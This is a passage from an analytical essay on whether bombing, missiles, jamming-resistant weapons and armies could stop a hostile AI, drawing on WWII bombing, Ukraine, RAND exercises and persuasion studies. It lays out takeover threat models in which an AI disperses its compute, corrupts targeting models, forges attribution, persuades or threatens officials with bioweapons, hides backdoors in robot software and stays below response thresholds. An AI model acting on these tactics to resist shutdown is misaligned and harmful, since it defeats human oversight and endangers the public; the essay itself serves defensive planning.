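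Repair crews worked as hard on the oil plants as others had at Schweinfurt. American bombers shut down the large plant at Leuna on May 12, and several thousand workers had it partly running again in about ten days. The bombers returned on May 28. The plant had recovered to 75 percent of capacity by early July, and the bombers hit it again on July 7. Allied air forces attacked Leuna 22 times before the end of the war, or about once every two weeks, and its output over that period averaged 9 percent of capacity.

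Much of the difference comes from the interval between attacks, which was two weeks at Leuna and four months at Schweinfurt. The rest comes from what the plants made. Bearings can be stored, and their makers could move lathes into other buildings. Germany had little fuel in reserve, and its synthetic fuel plants were too large to move indoors elsewhere.

A hostile AI's compute resembles both the fuel and bearing industries. Like fuel in 1944, it cannot be drawn from a stockpile, because a computation has to happen when the AI needs the answer. Giant data center campuses are also about as hard to move as fuel plants. But an AI could spread part of its work over smaller sites, as the bearing makers did, because a large share of the world's compute lies outside the biggest campuses. Chips are probably more fragile than lathes, which can survive a collapsed roof and a week of rain.

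Bombing has become far more accurate since the Second World War, while repair has changed much less. The Survey found that only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, and it took 6,552 bomber sorties to keep production down at the Leuna plant alone. A modern air force with guided weapons could do the same damage with a tiny fraction of those sorties, but it would still have to strike again once the plant was repaired.

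The Survey also judged that attacks on German power stations and substations, which the Allies never made a priority, would have seriously affected war production. That estimate is hypothetical, but the same reasoning applies to data centers. As Barrett-Taylor and Wilde point out, assessments of the campaign against Germany indicate that bombing would not have succeeded without the armies on the ground.

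### Ukraine's grid and Russia's refineries

Russia has been attacking Ukraine's power system since October 2022, and on November 23 that year it briefly blacked out most of the country. Engineers restored much of the supply within a couple of days. Later damage was harder to repair because Russia aimed more of its missiles at power stations. By mid-2024, Ukraine had lost more than two-thirds of its prewar generating capacity to destruction, damage or occupation, according to the International Energy Agency. The grid as a whole kept working, with long scheduled blackouts, electricity from the European Union, donated equipment and concrete shelters around the largest transformers.

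That is a poor result if Russia's aim was to make Ukraine surrender. But an AI in a data center might cope less well than Ukrainian households, because people can manage for a while on four hours of electricity a day, while a large training run would barely progress. Its operators could temporarily use backup generators, and might persuade or bribe someone to give their site priority for power.

Ukraine's strikes on Russian refineries show the effect of attacking faster more clearly. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Russian refining had fallen by only about 3 percent over the year despite heavy drone attacks, because refineries had spare capacity and repaired much of the damage. Regular attacks resumed in late October 2026, after an energy ceasefire collapsed. Within about two weeks they had disrupted nine of Russia's 35 largest refineries, according to Meduza's *Reuters: Ukraine has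 knocked out 30% of Russia's oil refining capacity* (2026). About a week later the number was 15, and Russia was refining 45 percent less oil than in late October, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone attacks have cut the amount of oil Russia refines* (2026).

*From Rostov to Perm, Ukraine's drones attacked 15 Russian refineries in November* (Zoria, 2026) puts Russian refining in the middle of that month at about half of capacity. Refining then fell to its lowest level in more than 20 years, according to *Russian oil refining drops to 20-year low* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026). Ukraine did this without heavy bombers, against a larger enemy with strong air defenses. But these figures cover one month. If Ukraine has to slow its attacks, the refineries will probably recover much of their output, as they did before.

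### Re-striking and repair

Suppose a site takes time R to repair and attackers hit it once every interval T. If T is shorter than R, the site never reopens. If T is longer, it runs for (T − R)/T of the time. A data center that takes 30 days to repair and is hit every 40 days would run a quarter of the time. Real plants reopen in stages, as Leuna did, so a campaign can partly succeed.

The same reasoning gives the number of weapons a long campaign would use. If one round of strikes takes W weapons and the damage lasts R years, holding the sites down takes about W/R weapons a year. For the 300 hypothetical sites, with damage checks:

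| What the strikes destroy | Aimpoints per site | Weapons per round | Repair time | Weapons per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling and other plant with parts in stock | 3 | 1,400 | 30 days | 17,000 |
| Server halls and chips | 10 | 4,680 | 6 months | 9,400 |
| Large transformers | 3 | 1,400 | 2.5 years | 560 |

The United States makes up to about 700 Tomahawks and JASSMs a year, which would keep up with repairs only in the last row. The first and last rows use the same number of weapons in each round, so the thirtyfold difference between them comes entirely from how long the damage lasts. This is why bombing tends to work best on equipment that is large, made to order and in short supply.

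The figures in these rows depend on repair times, some of which an opponent could shorten. A campus with its own gas turbines could keep running after losing its transformers. Operators could also keep spares, and a spare transformer already on site might be working within weeks. But an AI that wanted three spares at each of 300 sites would need 900 large transformers, and its front companies would have to join the same two-and-a-half-year queue as power companies.

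People fighting an AI could also lengthen the repair times without firing anything. An AI without robots would need human crews to rebuild its data halls and human companies to sell it parts, whereas the German government commanded its own workers and factories. Governments could forbid the sales and keep crews away from the sites. If a government protected the AI, that government could order its own workers to do the repairs, and how long the damage lasted would again depend on how many missiles the attackers had.

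## Whether the weapons would work and the orders would be given

The missile counts above would matter little if a hostile AI had broken into the software that a whole class of missiles relies on and could make hundreds fail at once. The AI might also prevent an attack by confusing, frightening or persuading the people who had to order it.

### Where a strike relies on computers

The Tomahawk shows how much software a strike involves. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees realistic weapons testing, describes a system in three parts: the missile, a control system on the ship or submarine that fires it, and a planning center where staff prepare missions and send them out. An error in the planning software could send a working missile to the wrong place. DOT&E has assessed how well recent upgrades to the planning and control software resist cyberattack,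 but the results are classified.

The table follows a strike on a known data center along the kill chain.

| Step | What it usually relies on | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Satellite images, intercepted signals, databases | A printed list of sites |
| Fix | Image-analysis software, satellite positioning | Coordinates that surveyors took in advance |
| Track | Sensors and the links that carry their data | Nothing, since the building doesn't move |
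| Target | Planning software, shared networks and increasingly AI | Paper plans that staff prepared earlier |
| Engage | A radio or satellite link for the order, and a guidance computer in the weapon | A courier for the order, and a weapon that steers without satellites |
| Assess | Satellite or drone images and software to read them | Aircrew, or people on the ground |

The replacements are slower, but planners would have time to prepare them against an exposed AI in three known buildings. They would be much less useful against a dispersed AI. To find a hidden copy, investigators would have to search power bills, bank transfers and network traffic, and most of those records are on computers the AI might have altered.

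### What official testers found

The US Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (October 2018) reported that the Pentagon was only beginning to grapple with how vulnerable its weapons were. It attributed the vulnerability to the computerization of weapons and a late start on protecting them. From 2012 to 2017, military testers routinely found mission-threatening flaws in nearly all the weapon systems under development. The testers took control of systems with relative ease and mostly went unnoticed, according to CyberScoop's *GAO report shows how easy it is to hack DOD weapon systems*.

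AFCEA's *GAO: U.S. Weapon Systems Easily Hacked* reports that in one test, two people took an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control of it. Another system kept out remote users but not insiders or people close by. The second case may be more worrying in a war with an AI, because an AI with human accomplices could have somebody on the base.

Progress since then has been uneven. When GAO followed up in 2021, only one of the four services it reviewed, the Air Force, had service-wide guidance on writing cybersecurity requirements into contracts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that fewer major programs were doing cybersecurity assessments ahead of key decisions than the year before. Among programs on a faster track for prototyping and fielding, four of 19 had done the recommended assessments on time or planned to, compared with three of 12 a year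 earlier.

Most programs also had no strategy for "zero trust", an approach in which a network checks every request for access, even from inside. Some told GAO that they didn't need one because their system had no network connection.

None of this proves that an outsider could disable a missile in wartime. The 2018 findings mostly concern systems still under development, and a late assessment doesn't mean a system is flawed. DOT&E judged half of the 12 systems it assessed in fiscal 2025 to be survivable, up from 30 percent over the previous nine years. But survivability includes resistance to bullets and blast as well as hacking, so that figure doesn't show how many of the systems could be hacked.

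Outsiders may learn less in future about whether weapons work. The test office oversaw between 237 and 266 programs a year from fiscal 2021 to 2024, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By September 2025 it oversaw 173. Some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, but the office had also lost staff, and GAO found gaps in its expertise on electronic warfare. GAO warned that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, though it identified no case of this.

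In its broader assessment of military networks for fiscal 2023, however, the test office (DOT&E) expected that an advanced adversary would probably degrade critical missions until the armed forces had better defenses and regularly practised fighting through an attack. It also reported that fairly simple attacks by radio, with harmful code hidden in the signal, had disrupted critical missions that year. Staying off the internet therefore doesn't fully protect a weapon that has a radio receiver.

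The year before, though, DOT&E had found that even partial use of zero trust, combined with experienced defenders, could help commands carry out their missions during a cyberattack. A military that practised with damaged networks could probably still launch some missiles, which might be enough against three campuses.

### AI that finds software flaws

Most of those findings come from small teams of human testers. AI has since made the search for flaws much faster and cheaper. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems searched real open-source programs in which the organizers had planted flaws. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its models had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating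 system and web browser.

An attacker that finds a flaw must still reach the machine, get past its other defenses, and cause the failure at a useful moment. Weapon software is harder to study than a browser because outsiders can't download a copy, although many weapons contain commercial parts that anyone can buy. An AI that had stolen a contractor's source code would have a large advantage.

Defenders can use the same tools on their own code, and they have better access to it. But weapons software is slow to fix. A browser company can send a fix to its users overnight, while a missile's owners have to test the change and install it on weapons in bunkers and on ships at sea. An AI that found many flaws at once could probably exploit some of them before the military fixed them.

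Using several kinds of weapon would make a strike less likely to fail because of a single flaw. Suppose an AI has a 30 percent chance of disabling any one kind. If a strike uses three kinds with nothing in common, the chance that all of them fail is 0.3 cubed, or about 3 percent. The real figure would be higher, because different weapons often share satellites, planning software and suppliers.

### Jamming in Ukraine

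An opponent can make a guided weapon miss without hacking it. Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing).

In Ukraine, Russian jamming made some American weapons nearly useless. The hit rate of satellite-guided Excalibur shells fell below 10 percent within months, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian electronic warfare jams some US weapons in Ukraine* (2024), which summarizes a Washington Post investigation. The jamming also affected HIMARS rockets. Ukraine stopped using Excalibur shells in 2023. The Sun Journal, which reprinted the investigation, quotes a Ukrainian assessment that Excalibur technology "in existing versions has lost its potential".

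At a hit rate of 10 percent, the formula for weapons per aimpoint gives 22 shells for a 90 percent chance of at least one hit, about half the earlier estimate of 45 for unguided shells. A heavily jammed Excalibur may therefore be only about twice as effective as an unguided shell, at many times the price.

Jamming had less effect on bombs with satellite guidance kits, called JDAMs. *Jamming JDAM*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, discusses leaked American documents suggesting that Russian jamming was making some of these bombs miss. The Defense Post's *Russian Jamming Reducing Accuracy of US Guided Weapons in Ukraine* summarizes RUSI's view that jamming makes the bombs less accurate without stopping them. As a backup, the kit has motion sensors that estimate the bomb's position from its movements. The US Air Force says that half of the bombs should land within 5 metres of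 the aimpoint with the satellite signal and within 30 metres without it.

How much this matters depends on the size of the target. If the misses scatter evenly in all directions, with the usual bell-shaped spread, the chance of landing within r metres is

1 − 0.5^((r/c)²),

where c is the distance within which half of the bombs land.

| Where the bomb must land | Chance with satellite signal | Bombs for a 90% chance | Chance when jammed | Bombs for a 90% chance |
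|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 metres, to wreck one transformer | 94% | 1 | 7% | 30 |
| Within 40 metres, to hit a large server hall | over 99% | 1 | 71% | 2 |

These figures leave out bombs that malfunction or never arrive. Even so, they show that jamming protects large transformers far better than server halls, because transformers are smaller. That makes it harder to attack the power supply through its transformers, which are attractive targets because they take so long to replace.

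Some weapons can steer without satellites. A Tomahawk can also compare the ground below it with stored maps and pictures, which suits a fixed target such as a building. Russia and Ukraine both fly small drones that trail a hair-thin optical fibre to carry the pilot's commands, so there is no radio link to jam. Most of these drones reach a few tens of kilometres at most. Each side in a jamming contest keeps adapting, as Russia did when it improved the antennas on its attack drones. An AI that could redesign its jammers faster than people could redesign their guidance might gain a lead, though somebody would still have to build the jammers and put them around its sites.

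### AI that helps choose targets

The United States used AI heavily in its war with Iran. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Anthropic's model Claude in the opening attack, even though President Trump had told federal agencies to stop doing business with the company. OpenAI had quickly signed an agreement with the Pentagon, and xAI had one for classified systems.

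Craig Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University who studies military lawyers, told Angelo that going from gathering intelligence to bombing could take up to six months in the Second World War and Vietnam. AI shortens the process by sorting through aerial images, phone tracking and informants' reports. Jones thinks it would have been almost impossible to strike Iran so quickly and so many times without AI, but also expects AI to multiply errors, which were already common among human planners.

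In a war with an AI, a planning model's errors might be deliberate. The hostile AI might be a version of the model that the military uses for planning, or might have tampered with that model. It could then leave its own sites off target lists or suggest sites that belong to somebody else. It could also make planning so slow and unreliable that officers stopped trusting the results. They would then have to replace the model during a crisis, possibly without knowing which other models were safe.

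This would be a severe handicap in a war with thousands of targets a week, but it would matter much less in an attack on three campuses with 40 aimpoints each. A small staff could choose those 120 aimpoints from building plans and satellite photographs in a few days, and could do it years before any crisis.

Drones complicate the choice between manual and automatic weapons. Amir Husain, who co-wrote a book on AI in war, told Angelo that some drones must act without human guidance when jamming cuts their signal. Putting AI on the drone makes it harder to jam, but adds software that somebody could have corrupted before launch. (Whole forces of such machines could also disobey, a danger that belongs with the armed AI.)

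### Weapons that need no network

Responsible Statecraft's *What happens if the robot army is defeated?* argues that connecting a weapon to a network creates a way to defeat it from a distance. It cites an F-35 fighter that crashed in South Carolina in 2023 after an electrical fault knocked out its radios, navigation and helmet display. The crash was an accident, but it shows how one fault can spread through tightly connected systems. The article also cites 12,077 cyberattacks on the Pentagon between 2015 and 2021, which is weaker evidence because the count includes all sorts of incidents on ordinary computer systems. The article recommends that forces be able to fight when they lose access to their networks.

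Some older weapons can work without computers or networks. A crew can aim a towed howitzer with a map, an optical sight and printed firing tables, and a remote hacker cannot interfere with the shell. An older tank with a mechanical backup sight can still fire if its electronics fail. Commanders can send orders by field telephone or on paper.

These weapons mainly lose range, accuracy and the ability to work together quickly. Without a shared picture of the battle, units react more slowly and are more likely to fire on their own side. They may also run short of fuel and ammunition, because the system for ordering supplies uses computers even if the guns do not.

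Old weapons often become more complex as they are upgraded. The B-52 bomber first flew in the 1950s, and the US Air Force plans to keep it in service through the 2050s with new engines, cockpit displays and a modern radar. According to GAO's 2026 assessment, the engine program will run two key cybersecurity tests only after production starts, although Pentagon guidance recommended running them during development, when flaws are easier to fix.

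The losses would hardly matter against an exposed AI on friendly territory, because soldiers with a paper order could still walk in and turn off the power. Destroying a site 1,500 kilometres away in another country would require aircraft or missiles, all of which depend on software at some point. A sensible force would keep some of each kind and practise planning at least a few long-range strikes by hand.

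### RAND's exercise with simulated advisers

The weapons are useless if nobody orders a strike. The best evidence on how officials might behave is RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, which opens with a deadly cyberattack on Los Angeles. RAND ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players. A facilitator played the national security adviser, and the players did not need to prepare.

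Seven of the 50 players were current or former senior decision-makers, and ten were current or former government staff. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. In one run every player was a current or former official, and in another only one was. So the runs were closer to a series of well-informed discussions than to a test of how a real cabinet would act under pressure.

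In every run, the players first tried to work out who was responsible. The best response to one culprit could rule out the best response to another. Smith and colleagues report that if China was to blame, players saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were to blame, players wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.

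That is why attribution came before any choice of weapon. Attribution is also an obvious thing for a hostile AI to attack. By forging evidence that points to a foreign government, the AI could get the missiles fired at the wrong target without hacking any of them.

But the players did worry about time. They wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and said that not knowing would push them toward more aggressive action. So they looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defenses of military command systems, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles.

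Players disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might help by destroying potentially dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis. Players also doubted that the government could shut down all the vulnerable machines, since private companies own most of them and many come from abroad.

By the second turn, the players knew that AI agents were responsible, and in all four runs they wanted to attack them but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Because the agents had already dispersed, the game provides little evidence about whether conventional strikes would work, but it suggests that officials might be willing to use drastic force once they were sure who the enemy was. RAND gave the players that certainty after one week of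 game time, but reaching it in a real crisis might take months.

### How far AI persuasion goes

An AI might try to talk people out of attacking it. Experiments published in 2025 give some idea of how persuasive chatbots were then.

The largest study, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Participants discussed an issue with a model and then rated their agreement with a statement about it. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group, and by about 26 points among people who had started out disagreeing. About 40 percent of the effect of an ordinary conversation remained a month later. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to half, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The methods that made models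 more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Other experiments compared the persuasiveness of AI and people. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate either a person or the model GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debaters 64 percent of the time, excluding ties. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 1,242 people a quiz in which a human or an AI tried to steer them toward particular answers, sometimes wrong ones. Quiz takers followed the AI about 68 percent of the time and the human persuaders, who could earn a bonus for success, about 60 percent.

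Firm loyalties are harder to shift. Hause Lin and colleagues tested about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. That is a larger shift than most campaign advertisements produce, but it would rarely change a vote.

Persuading people in these experiments is very different from turning an officer or a cabinet. The participants were volunteers with little at stake, and most of them only had to move a slider or pick an answer, whereas an officer who disobeys an order can go to prison. Officers and ministers also talk to colleagues, have staff who check claims, and would know that the enemy was an AI trying to manipulate them. But the experiments may also understate the danger, because they used models that are now out of date and conversations that lasted a few minutes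 instead of months, and none of the models could offer a bribe or threaten to publish a secret.

In the interview with Shulman, Patel gave Lyndon Johnson as a human example of slow deception. For decades, Johnson convinced segregationist politicians from the American South that he was on their side. They helped him rise, and as president he did more for civil rights than almost anyone before him. Experiments with ten-minute chats don't measure that kind of skill. But Shulman expects people to resist persuasion, and he told Patel only that it might make the difference as one tool among several.

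The number of people the AI has to win over matters as much as how persuasive it is. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of turning any given official. If it needs five members of a nine-person cabinet, its chance of success is about one in a thousand. If any one of 20 people can delay or leak the order, its chance of turning at least one is 88 percent. These figures assume that officials decide independently, but in practice the first convert would try to persuade the others. Still, an AI would probably find it much easier to cause a delay than to win a vote, and a few days might be all it needed to copy itself elsewhere.

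### The threat of mass death

An AI that couldn't persuade leaders not to attack it could still deter them with threats. Shulman's hostage argument is that leaders might not bomb the servers of an AI able to kill most of their citizens. This depends on how easily an AI could make biological weapons. The Soviet Union employed about 50,000 people on biological weapons and, in Shulman's view, achieved little because the technology of the time was poor. An AI with far greater scientific ability might do much better with far fewer people.

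Governments would have to treat such an AI more like a nuclear power than like a criminal, and they couldn't tell whether it would keep its promises of good treatment. Shulman doesn't think this threat alone would be enough to take over the world, but he expects it to deter many countermeasures.

The AI could also divide its opponents. Shulman describes a disease that kills slowly and that the AI can already treat, so that those who surrender live while others visibly die. The AI might also threaten individual leaders, whose movements it could follow by hacking their devices. Some leaders who would risk their country's population in a war might not risk their own families. Or the AI might offer advanced technology to a government that protected it.

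The threat may not be credible, because an exposed AI depends on people for electricity and repairs, and killing most of them would soon shut it down. The threat is believable only if the AI doesn't mind being destroyed, or already has the self-sufficient industrial base that Shulman thinks would be so hard to build. A smaller threat, against one city or one country, would be easier to believe because carrying it out would do the AI less harm.

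Patel's reply, that giving in leads to a total loss anyway, can be put as a comparison. Let s be the chance that a strike prevents the release of the weapon, c the chance that the AI (or its accomplices) would carry out the threat if the strike failed to prevent it, and w the chance that waiting ends in an equally bad disaster. Leaders who only want to avoid that disaster should strike if

(1 − s) × c < w.

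With s at 0.5 and c at 0.8, the left side is 0.4. A leader who puts the chance that waiting ends in disaster at 60 percent should strike, and one who puts it at 30 percent should wait. Nobody would know these numbers. The AI would use all its promises to try to make w look small, and a disease already in the hands of accomplices in several countries would bring s close to zero.

This makes the hostage argument one of the best reasons to doubt that strikes would happen, but it applies only once the AI has the weapon. Before then, it is a reason to act early. Vaccines, protective equipment and stricter controls on laboratories that make DNA to order would weaken the threat without firing at the AI.

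### Other reasons to hesitate

People use the same data centers a hostile AI would, as the Yandex outages showed, and the military's planning software may run on servers the military would have to destroy. Leaders would be asking voters to accept harm that was sure to happen to prevent a disaster that some experts would say was never going to happen.

Operators could reduce this harm by moving essential services off the largest AI campuses or keeping tested backups elsewhere. Attackers could also cut the power instead of destroying the chips, and restore it if they turned out to be wrong. But if hospitals and banks depend on the AI model itself, they would lose it whether attackers cut the power or destroyed the chips, and would need an older model or a way of working without one.

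Bombing a site in another country without that country's consent is an act of war, and its government may believe that the AI is harmless or that the accusation is an excuse to cripple its industry. The natural first step would be to show that government the evidence and ask it to switch the machines off. It may reasonably distrust digital evidence from a country whose networks an AI has penetrated, so a joint visit by inspectors would be more convincing. If it still refuses, the attackers have to decide whether the AI is more dangerous than a war with that country.

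Escalation is the worst of these risks when the site belongs to a nuclear power. Its radar operators would see missiles coming without knowing that the target was a server hall. The attackers could announce the strike first and use obviously conventional weapons, as Yudkowsky wanted governments to do for rogue training clusters. But a warning would give the AI time to leave. Players in all four of RAND's runs wanted a private channel to China so that the two governments could discuss rogue AI before any crisis.

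### Agreeing on a plan beforehand

Many of these objections would be weaker if governments had settled the difficult questions in advance, but they mostly haven't. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which losing control of an AI should trigger an emergency response. Governments and companies also haven't agreed on a definition of such an incident or on its warning signs. The study recommends that AI companies write procedures for escalating a response and practise them regularly. RAND's players also said the United States had not done the thinking it would need.

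Setting a threshold is difficult because false alarms would probably outnumber real ones. Suppose one serious AI incident in a thousand is the start of a takeover attempt, and investigators recognize 95 percent of real attempts but wrongly raise the alarm in 2 percent of other cases. A thousand incidents would then produce about 20 false alarms and one real one.

Bombing a city's main data center on those odds would be reckless, but it could be reasonable to disconnect the site from the internet for a day, or cut its power, while people investigated. A workable plan would therefore start with reversible steps and keep missiles for cases in which those steps failed or somebody prevented them by force. If an AI fought to keep its power on, that would also be much stronger evidence that it was hostile.

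The plan would have to specify who can order each step, and who takes over if that person is dead, unreachable or compromised. It would need backup communications and a way to authenticate orders, because an AI that can imitate a president's voice could forge an order to attack or to stand down. Letting local commanders act on their own would make the plan harder to block, but would also make an unauthorized or mistaken strike more likely.

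Publicly committing to a response in advance can also help against threats, because an AI then gains less by frightening leaders one at a time. Leaders could still back down, since no plan can force a president to risk millions of deaths. An AI that had read the plan could also try to stay just below the thresholds for a response, so governments might want to announce that thresholds exist without publishing exactly what they are.

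## Tanks, artillery and aircraft against an AI with its own robots

Tanks are little use against software, but they can shoot robots that an AI commands. The robots would need electricity and spare parts, and they would be built in factories at fixed locations, which armies could attack. Human armies' chances would depend on how many robots the AI has and how fast it can make more.

### How an AI could come to command robots

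The AI might not have to build an army, because rival governments could build robot armies and then lose control of them, as in the slowest of the takeovers that Shulman described to Patel. Shulman expects the danger to be greatest when the rivals are closely matched. A country with a lead of a year or two can put off building robots that might overthrow it, but its leaders may decide that waiting is riskier once a competitor has nearly caught up. Governments could lose control even without building a robot army, since an AI that already ran the mines, trucks and assembly lines could later use them to make weapons.

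Patel doubted that people would be naive enough to give one AI access to every robot. Shulman replied that by then AI systems would have designed the robots' software and could have built weaknesses into it. Patel noted that a human had described a similar trick in 1984, when Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, explained how a doctored compiler (the program that translates code for the machine) could put a secret password into Unix while the source code looked clean. Hiding something similar in robots from many suppliers would be harder, especially if people checked them with tools the AI had not helped make.

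Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Rodriguez that senior American officers want to keep humans in control. But those officers may feel they have to match the speed of a rival whose machines decide faster, even if the machines' decisions are worse. Some warships have had an automatic mode against incoming missiles since the 1980s, and Scharre expects machine control to spread along whole fronts over several decades. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, machines take control much sooner. The US government in the scenario puts AI throughout its armed forces because the AI does well on tests and China is close behind, and the AI keeps citing the race as a reason to deploy it more widely.

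Kokotajlo's other route is to convert car plants. He told Rodriguez that the company that owned the AI would buy the plants or partner with their owners, and use them to make self-driving vehicles and robots for factories, mines and building sites. It would also want many machine tools. At first it would pay millions of people to work in special economic zones, and later the robots would build more robots. Kokotajlo puts the upper limit at an economy that doubles every few weeks or even hours, because grass doubles in weeks and algae in hours. Grass and algae show that physics allows such growth, but nobody has designed a factory that can copy itself from sunlight, water and soil.

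Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* expects industrial growth to start later and proceed more slowly than the rapid improvement of AI itself, with AI directing human workers in the first stage. Those workers could still stop the growth by refusing to work. Informed people disagree about how long the AI would need human workers. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR thinks AI able to run its own mines, factories and chip fabs is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it may never arrive.

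### Robots and drones in 2026

Robots with arms and legs are still rare. Manufacturers shipped a little over 13,000 humanoids in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). They shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), and most of the latest growth came from robots that serve the public in places like parks and shops. Counterpoint Research, which produced that count, forecast over 50,000 for the whole year in *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Nobody has an exact figure, and the counts for the first half of the year collected in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) range from 19,100 to over 30,000.

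If every humanoid from these two years could fight, they would make a force roughly the size of the British Army. But Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, write that most of today's humanoids can't do much genuinely useful work. Their estimates for other kinds of robot show where the large numbers are:

| Type | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
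| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones, civilian and military | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Armed drones already exist in the millions. Ukraine made more than 4 million drones in 2025 and planned to make more than 7 million in 2026 (Wall, 2026, *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units*). Independent analysts expected 5 or 6 million (TechRadar, *More than any other country in the world*). The United States makes only about 100,000 combat drones a year (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*). Ground robots are fewer, but their numbers are growing. Ukrainian forces received nearly 15,000 in 2025, three times as many as the year before (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV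 drones*).

An AI that broke into all of these machines tomorrow would therefore control many flying weapons but very few machines that can repair a power line. Even the drones would depend on people to fit their batteries and explosives, and most small attack drones fly only once.

This could change within a few years. Denain and Rivière estimate how fast production of humanoid robots might grow if demand suddenly became enormous. An American car plant could convert to making them in six to ten months, and a Chinese company could build a new factory in six to nine. Precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into a joint's slow, strong movement, would run short first. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and world output of the scarcest kinds would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If the surge in demand came at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3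 million humanoids a year would clearly be achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

Todd's forecast in *How quickly could robots scale up?* is much bolder. He thinks converted car plants could bring production to a billion robots within five years, though he adds that it could take much longer. A reader objected that the flow of materials usually limits production more than the factory does. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary managers and engineers run the expansion, so an AI that organized supplies better might beat their figures.

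Reducers would be a target much like Germany's ball bearings in 1943, and an AI could protect itself much as Germany did, by stockpiling them and designing robots that need fewer. Reducer makers can also expand production more easily than chip companies because they don't need clean rooms.

### What each weapon could do

The table compares the main conventional weapons. The entries on fuel and crews are typical of American equipment.

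| Weapon | Against robots in the field | Against supply lines and factories | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | Destroys ground robots, but drones find it easily | Reaches them only with an advancing army | Four crew, up to 1,900 litres of fuel at a fill, heavy recovery vehicles |
| Artillery | Hits ground robots and launch sites, but not drones in flight | Useful within about 30 km | Five to ten crew, about 45 kg of shell per shot, new barrels |
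| Crewed aircraft | Can attack columns and depots | Can wreck many buildings once air defenses are down | Pilots with years of training, several tonnes of fuel per flight, a working air base |
| Long-range missile | Too scarce and costly | Good against factories, bridges and substations | Few people, but months or years to replace |
| Cheap drone | Can hunt robots one at a time | Short-range types hit trucks, long-range types hit plants | A pilot or onboard AI, a data link, batteries, constant replacements |

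### Tanks in range of drones

The war in Ukraine is the best guide to how armor fares against large numbers of small drones. *Innovation and Adaptation*, a US Army War College publication, estimates that Russia lost more than 5,000 tanks and infantry vehicles in 2024. In 2025 Russia mostly stopped using armored vehicles, even though it had taken many thousands out of storage. Drones easily spotted approaching vehicles, but men on foot could often slip past. Euromaidan Press' *Russia parked the tanks in 2025—and gained 30% more ground* (2026) reports that the change worked, but with heavy infantry casualties.

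Small drones account for 60 to 70 percent of Russia's damaged and destroyed equipment and about 80 percent of battlefield casualties, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army. Watling's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025) describes a belt about 30 kilometres deep in which Ukrainian drones systematically wear down Russian forces. Sensors detect an attacking force while it is still assembling, and guided weapons can then destroy the vehicles it most needs, such as those that clear mines, before they reach the front.

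An AI could be a more dangerous opponent than either army fighting in Ukraine. Most drones there are remotely piloted, so each side trains thousands of pilots and hunts the other's. An AI could fly its drones with copies of itself, or with a small model on board each one, and would lose no pilots. Scharre also told Rodriguez that ten thousand drones working together would be far more dangerous than ten thousand that each look for their own target. Human commanders can't direct that many at once, which is why armies have squads, companies and battalions.

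Tanks would still have some use. The military writer David Axe points out that drones are effective in defense only while their communications work. If the links fail, there may be little else to stop an armored attack. People could create such an opening by jamming the AI's drones or destroying the computers that steer them, but drones steered by onboard software would keep flying. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* puts the zone of greatest danger at 15 to 25 kilometers from the front. It also describes the combination of deeper strikes and mechanized attacks as the start of a new phase of the war in Ukraine.

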